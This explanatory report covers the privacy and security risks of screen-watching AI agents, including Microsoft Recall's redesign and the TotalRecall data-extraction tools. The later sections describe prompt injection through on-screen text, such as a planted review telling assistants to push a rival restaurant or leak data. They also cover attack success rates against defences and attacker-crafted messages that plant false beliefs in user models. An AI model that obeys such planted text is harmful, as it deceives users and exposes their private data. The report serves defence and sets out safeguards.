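In *Bărbulescu v. Romania* (2017), an employer had read an engineer's messages on a work account, including messages to his brother and his fiancée. The European Court of Human Rights found a violation of his right to private life, partly because the Romanian courts had not established whether he had been warned about the nature and extent of the monitoring. In December 2024, France's data protection regulator fined a property company €40,000 for excessive surveillance of its staff. The company's software measured periods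 of inactivity and regularly took screenshots, and the company also filmed its employees continuously.

A proactive agent may capture as much as that software did, though for a different purpose. An employer that introduces one to help staff should keep managers from reading the records and make a binding promise not to use them to assess performance. Otherwise, an employee who accepts help with a formula might also give the employer evidence that they work slowly.

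The EU's AI Act bans most systems that infer employees' emotions from biometric data. Guidelines the European Commission published in 2025 count the way a person types as biometric data, but not the content of what they write. The ban could therefore cover an agent that inferred stress from an employee's typing rhythm, but it would not cover one that inferred stress from their emails, though the GDPR would still apply to both.

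### What regulators have said

Regulators began asking Microsoft about Recall, its screen recorder, soon after the company announced it in May 2024. The BBC's *UK watchdog looking into Microsoft AI taking screenshots* reported that the ICO was "making enquiries with Microsoft", and the Irish regulator told Fortune (2024) that it had also contacted the company for more information. Both were requesting information, not ruling that Recall broke the law. Microsoft said that Recall stored its data only on the user's device.

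SCL's *ICO issues report on agentic AI* summarises the risks the ICO listed in January 2026 for AI agents of every kind. The risks include purposes set too broadly, the use of more personal information than a task needs, unintended inferences about special categories of data, and the concentration of personal information in assistants. All of them apply to an agent that watches the screen.

In October 2026, the ICO said that it had contacted OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and the UK's AI Security Institute about recent tests and deployments of agents. Richard Nevinson, the ICO's director of technology regulation, said that an agent's autonomy "is not an excuse for poor compliance" (Stan, 2026, *ICO secures data changes from 10 AI developers, turns to AI agents*). The ICO also opened a six-week call for evidence on agents.

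The most direct statement about people like the friend is the Data Protection Commission's *DPC statement on AI agents, other personalised intelligence tools* (December 4, 2026). The commission warned that when someone connects an agent to their email or private messages, the people they communicate with probably don't know that the agent exists or that it may process their data. Several companies had planned to train AI models on data their agents extracted from private messages. The commission told them that this doesn't comply with the GDPR, and they committed not to do it.

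That helps bystanders, but only to a limited extent, because the statement deals specifically with training. An agent can still process the friend's message to suggest a table, store a summary of the message and retrieve that summary next year without training a model on it. The commission says it will continue to assess other data protection issues that agents raise.

### Why some features reach Europe late

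OpenAI left the EU, the UK and Switzerland out of Chronicle's April 2026 launch, saying only that it was "not yet available" there. Fla reports in *Codex expands app features in the EEA, UK, and Switzerland* that Chronicle has since reached the European Economic Area (EEA), the UK and Switzerland as an opt-in preview. Computer History arrived there a week after its launch elsewhere. When dots launched on September 29, Pro subscribers in those places had no access. On November 19, OpenAI introduced a new mobile app for Pro users in regions with dots, and the rollout still excluded the EEA, the UK and Switzerland, along with Korea.

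OpenAI gave no reason in any of these announcements. Data protection law is an obvious guess, with some support. The Data Protection Commission describes a voluntary process in which companies discuss new products with it before launching them in Europe, so that it can identify serious risks early. This process can influence a product's design and could plausibly delay its launch.

But the commission doesn't connect this process to any delay by OpenAI, and its December statement doesn't name the companies involved. The delay could also have come from different laws, translation, or a decision to start with fewer users, and one week is too short to infer much about the cause. A feature's arrival in Europe also doesn't show that a regulator has approved it, so an employer there still has to check whether its use of Computer History is lawful.

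## Protecting the record from theft and hostile content

Privacy law restricts companies and employers, but it won't stop a thief from copying the record. Developers also have to worry about what goes into the record, because an agent that processes everything on the screen will process text that someone wrote to mislead it.

Recall, Microsoft's screen recorder for Windows, is the best-documented example of the risk of theft. Microsoft has redesigned its security, and the same researcher has extracted data from both versions. Recall searches its record only when the user asks, so it isn't a proactive agent, but a proactive agent needs a similar record.

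### Recall's first design

Microsoft announced Recall on May 20, 2024, as a feature of Copilot+ PCs, which have a chip for running AI models. It would save pictures of the screen, called snapshots, and let the user search them. Microsoft presented this as safe because the snapshots stayed on the computer.

According to Tom's Guide's *Windows Recall*, Recall's snapshots were only as well encrypted as the user's drive, which on some computers was hardly encrypted at all. Good drive encryption protects a laptop that is switched off, but once the user signs in, Windows decrypts files for the programs the user runs, including malware. The BL:UF's *Microsoft Rebuilt Windows Recall After a Security Disaster* reports that any app on the machine could have extracted the whole database. The security researcher Alexander Hagenah built a tool, TotalRecall, that did this.

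In June, Microsoft promised in *Update on the Recall preview feature for Copilot+ PCs* to decrypt snapshots only when the user signed in with Windows Hello, which can check a face or fingerprint. The company also made Recall opt-in, then withdrew it from the launch. According to a timeline by the blogger Voss, Microsoft released the redesigned preview in November 2024 and the general version in April 2025.

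### What the new design stops

Microsoft's *Update on Recall security and privacy architecture* (2024) describes the redesign. Recall encrypts each snapshot with a separate key. The computer's security chip protects the keys, and only code inside an enclave can use them. The enclave is a section of memory that the hypervisor, a layer of software beneath Windows, isolates from everything else, including administrators and the core of Windows.

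To search, the user signs in with Windows Hello. The enclave then decrypts what it needs, runs the search and releases only the results. This access expires after a while, and limits on repeated queries make it harder to extract everything at once. The enclave also protects the search index, because the lists of numbers that represent each snapshot's meaning can reveal the snapshot's contents. If the enclave detects tampering with Recall's settings, it restores secure defaults.

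These protections stop different people.

| Who wants the record | What stops them | What remains exposed |
|---|---|---|
| A thief with a switched-off laptop | Encryption at rest | Little, if the thief can't sign in |
| Someone sitting at the user's unlocked computer | A separate sign-in for Recall | Everything, if they know the PIN that Recall accepts as a fallback |
| Another user, or malware with administrator rights | Keys that only the enclave can use | Results that have left the enclave |
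| Malware in the user's own account | The enclave, until the user signs in to Recall | Whatever the enclave then releases |
| A court that can compel the user | None of these | Everything still stored |

The PIN is a weakness in a shared home, where a partner may well know it. Microsoft allows the PIN so that a broken fingerprint reader doesn't lock users out of their history.

Recall also has a filter, on by default, that reduces the number of passwords, national ID numbers and card numbers it stores. The filter would probably miss a friend's remark about antidepressants, which lacks their recognisable formats.

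### The second TotalRecall

On March 6, 2026, Hagenah reported a new tool, TotalRecall Reloaded, to Microsoft. It runs inside the ordinary Windows program that receives Recall's results after they are decrypted, so it doesn't have to break the encryption or enter the enclave. iTnews' *Microsoft says new Windows Recall bypass isn't a vulnerability* reports that the tool needs only the signed-in user's access, not administrator rights.

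The tool can open Recall, which prompts the user to sign in, or wait for the user to open it. Windows Central's *Why this Windows Recall feature raises real security questions* adds that the exposure can continue long after the user stops using Recall. Even without a sign-in, the tool can take the most recent snapshots and some information about the database, or delete the whole database.

Microsoft ruled in April that this wasn't a vulnerability, because the tool operates within Recall's documented design. That is partly fair, since Microsoft's 2024 description already treated the interface outside the enclave as untrusted. Pureinfotech's *Windows 11 Recall tool exposes data risks* says Microsoft had claimed its architecture would prevent malware from taking advantage of a user's sign-in, but Microsoft wrote that it "restricts" such attempts. Malware in the user's account could also take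 its own screenshots, even without Recall.

But malware on its own can capture only what happens while it is running, whereas Recall's snapshots also contain earlier activity. If malware runs for three days before the user removes it, it could collect three days of activity on its own, or 93 days if Recall has kept 90 days of snapshots. Microsoft's argument is also weaker for the data that the tool gets without a sign-in, since the promise in the 2024 description was that snapshots would be available "only after you authenticate".

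In any agent, the program that displays or uses the results needs as much protection as the database. Microsoft runs the service that fetches snapshots as a protected process, which Windows shields from interference by other programs. The program that Hagenah's tool entered evidently lacked effective protection of this kind.

### Apps that block Recall, and its state in late 2026

Some developers decided not to rely on Microsoft's protections. Proton, which sells privacy software, reports in *Disable Windows Recall* that the messaging app Signal, the browser Brave and the ad blocker AdGuard have taken steps to shield their users. Signal sets a flag on its window that video services use to prevent copying, so screenshots of the window come out blank. Brave reports every tab to Windows as private, and Recall never saves private browsing.

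This protects the friend in the dinner example if the user's chat app blocks Recall, but the friend can't check whether it does. Signal's flag is also meant to block images of the screen, so it wouldn't necessarily stop a recorder that reads text through the accessibility interface, as Computer History does.

Company-managed computers don't have Recall unless an administrator allows it, according to Microsoft's *Manage Recall*. Since April 2026, administrators have also been able to keep documents with chosen sensitivity labels out of snapshots, according to Microsoft's *Endpoint DLP expands protection to Copilot PC Recall snapshots* (2026). This protection is off by default. Microsoft has deployed Recall to its own employees.

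In the European Economic Area, users can export their snapshots to other apps and websites. Only the user can start an export, according to Microsoft's *Export Recall snapshots*. The enclave no longer controls access to the exported copy, so the copy's safety depends on the app or website that receives it.

Recall remains opt-in, and Microsoft's undated support page, *Privacy and control over your Recall experience*, still labels it a preview. In September 2026, The BL:UF put the share of Windows 11 computers that can run it below 10%. In October, Microsoft was testing an alternative called Context Vault, or Project Pantheon, which doesn't take automatic screenshots. TechRadar's *Windows 11 could get a very different take on Recall* reports that users have to install it from the Microsoft Store and add material by hand. Huculak (2026), in *Microsoft’s Project Pantheon could be the Recall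 alternative Windows 11 needs*, also describes it as an app for saving selected content and searching it later. Adding material by hand avoids accidental recording, but an agent that relied on Context Vault couldn't notice a dinner that the user hadn't saved.

The German news report *Windows 11* (2026) said in November that Microsoft apparently plans to roll out Recall, its automatic recording feature, more widely after making some changes.

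### When content gives the orders

Encryption doesn't protect an agent from hostile text, because the agent has to read the text to do its job. A language model receives its developer's instructions, the user's request and the contents of a web page as one sequence of tokens. Training can make the model give the page less authority, but it may still treat part of the page as an instruction and follow it, which is how prompt injection attacks work.

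Suppose the user looks up Olmo on a review site, and one review contains a line telling AI assistants to recommend a rival restaurant. A person would dismiss the line, but an agent might follow it and offer to book the rival. If the agent could also send messages, a similar line could tell it to pass on the user's private data.

As OpenAI warned about Chronicle, recording the screen increases this risk. A reactive agent encounters hostile text mainly in material it opens for a task, whereas an agent that watches the screen processes every advert, email and comment the user scrolls past. If one item in 10,000 contained a planted instruction and the agent processed 2,000 items a day, it would encounter one about every five days.

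Developers can train the model to resist such text, or add a filter that looks for it. Both help, but neither is reliable. In August 2025, Anthropic tested its browser agent on 123 attacks, which succeeded 23.6% of the time without extra safeguards and 11.2% with them. By November, it reported a success rate of about 1% for a newer model with stronger safeguards, though in a different test. At that rate, an attacker who reached 10,000 users would succeed with about 100 of them.

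Low attack success rates can also be misleading if the attacks weren't adapted to the defence being tested. In *The Attacker Moves Second* (October 2025), Nasr, Carlini and colleagues adapted their attacks to each of 12 published defences. Their success rate was above 90% against most of them, although the original papers had reported rates near zero for most of the defences.

Limiting what a deceived agent can do is therefore safer. To steal data, an attacker needs the agent to process hostile text, have access to private information and be able to send something out. A screen-watching agent meets the first two conditions by design, so developers should restrict its ability to send data out. Muse's Sentinel agent is a defence of this kind, but it can also fail, especially if it processes the same hostile text.

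Coco also limits the damage from a planted instruction by letting its observing model only write notes and decide whether to help. The instruction can't make that model send an email, for example. But a second agent may later use a note while carrying out a task, and if the note repeats the planted instruction, that agent could still follow it.

### False beliefs in the user model

Hostile content can also do damage without containing any instructions. In the email study by Shaikh and colleagues, the phishing email that GUM mistook for a participant's interest led to an inference with what the participant called "a decently high confidence rating". That email wasn't aimed at GUM, but an attacker could write messages designed to cause false inferences, and every application that relied on the user model would then use them.

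A false belief can last much longer than a planted instruction, which may affect only one task. The system's confidence in that belief can also rise. If GUM merged beliefs drawn from two emails by the same scammer, as it merged the two about ice cream, it would treat the repetition as confirmation. A better system would count independent sources instead of messages. It would also separate what the user did from what the user only received, so that ten unread emails about an investment scheme couldn't establish an interest in investing.

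Shaikh and colleagues suggest asking the user to confirm anything that seems out of character, filtering content as spam filters and ad blockers do, and adding a component that considers whether someone is trying to trick GUM. They didn't test any of these. Asking for confirmation would miss a false belief that fits the user, such as one based on a fake message from Olmo asking for a deposit, since the user is planning to eat there. It would also annoy users whose lives had changed.

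Coco has two features that should help, although nobody has tested them against attacks either. The prompt for its observing model labels older propositions "retrieval hints", not evidence of what is on the screen now, which makes false beliefs less likely to be reinforced. In the normal version of the app, a revised preference takes effect only after the user approves it. Users couldn't edit preferences in the week-long study, so its results don't show how often they would catch a bad rule.

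### What local processing protects

An agent that runs on the user's own computer doesn't need to send the record to a provider. Keeping the record there protects it from the provider's employees and from anyone who breaks into the provider's servers. It also limits what a court can demand from the company. OpenAI's promise not to keep screen data has an exception for legal requirements, which courts sometimes impose. In May 2025, a US court hearing The New York Times's copyright case ordered OpenAI to preserve ChatGPT conversations that it would otherwise have deleted.

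GUM shows how hard local processing was even recently. Shaikh and colleagues write that all data stays on the user's device, but in their studies the models ran on data-centre chips that the team controlled. The two models had 70 and 72 billion parameters, far too many for most home computers. Gumbo also used Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash to search the web or run code.

Coco's observing model is much smaller. Shao and colleagues measured its speed on an RTX 5090 gaming graphics card and on a DGX Spark during one person's real computer use. The last two rows come from their separate test with simulated users, which used rewritten instructions.

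| | RTX 5090 | DGX Spark |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Qwen3.5-9B | Qwen3.5-35B-A3B |
| Average time per observation | 2.84 s | 7.52 s |
| Median time | 2.42 s | 6.63 s |
| Time that 5% of observations exceed | 6.97 s | 18.68 s |
| F1 | 0.48 | 0.43 |
| False alarms, as a share of moments when no help was wanted | 24.9% | 13.0% |

This is fast enough for most offers. If a request arrived every 15 seconds, the graphics card would be busy about a fifth of the time and the DGX Spark about half. But the DGX Spark would still be processing more than one observation in 20 when the next request arrived. It also ran a compressed version of its model, which might score slightly differently from the version used in the simulated-user test.

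Some of Coco's efficiency comes from discarding frames. In a replay of 30 minutes of activity, frame selection cut the wait for the model's first output by more than 40% on both machines. The threshold for a new frame was a mean squared error of 8,000, equivalent to about an eighth of the screen turning from white to black. A small change, such as the friend's edit to the dinner time, is far too small to trigger one.

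The models' quality is much less impressive than their speed, since a rule of always offering help scores 0.44, which falls between the two models' scores. Shao and colleagues tested only models that can run locally, so their results don't show how much accuracy a user gives up by avoiding the cloud. They also didn't measure energy use, which could matter a lot on a laptop.

Some of the record can still leave the computer, because the agent that prepares the help currently uses larger cloud models, which Shao and colleagues don't name. That agent works from Coco's notes and propositions, so the raw screenshots may stay on the computer while a sentence such as "the user's friend is taking antidepressants" goes to the cloud provider.

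Coco, as described in the paper, calls the second agent as soon as the observing model decides to help, before the user clicks "Help me with this". It could therefore send private context to the cloud even if the user ignores the offer. A local model could instead prepare a short request with only the booking details and show it to the user before anything leaves the machine.

Local processing also does not protect the record from malware on the computer. It may even make a stolen laptop more valuable to a thief, unless the agent encrypts the record as carefully as Recall now does.

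### Safeguards in order of priority

The first two safeguards come first because they work even if every later one fails.

1. **Leave sensitive apps out of the record.** Nobody can steal, demand or leak what the agent never stored. Excluding email and chat also removes two of the easiest routes for planting false beliefs.
2. **Delete early.** A short retention period limits what malware or a court can get. With two days of history instead of 90, the malware in the earlier example would collect five days of activity instead of 93.
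3. **Observe locally, and ask before sending context to the cloud.** This protects the record from the provider and from anyone who can compel or hack the provider.
4. **Encrypt the record separately from the drive and require a fresh sign-in to open it.** This stops thieves and most other people who use the computer.
5. **Isolate the processing, protect the program that displays the results, and release only a few results per sign-in.** This limits what malware can take from a user who has signed in.
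6. **Give the model that processes the screen no power to act, and require approval for messages, purchases and uploads.** A planted instruction can then do less harm, even if the model follows it.
7. **Label incoming content and don't treat it as the user's own behaviour.** This makes it harder for spam, adverts and phishing to create false beliefs.
8. **Link every belief to its evidence.** When a false belief does get in, the user can delete it along with everything the agent inferred from the same message.
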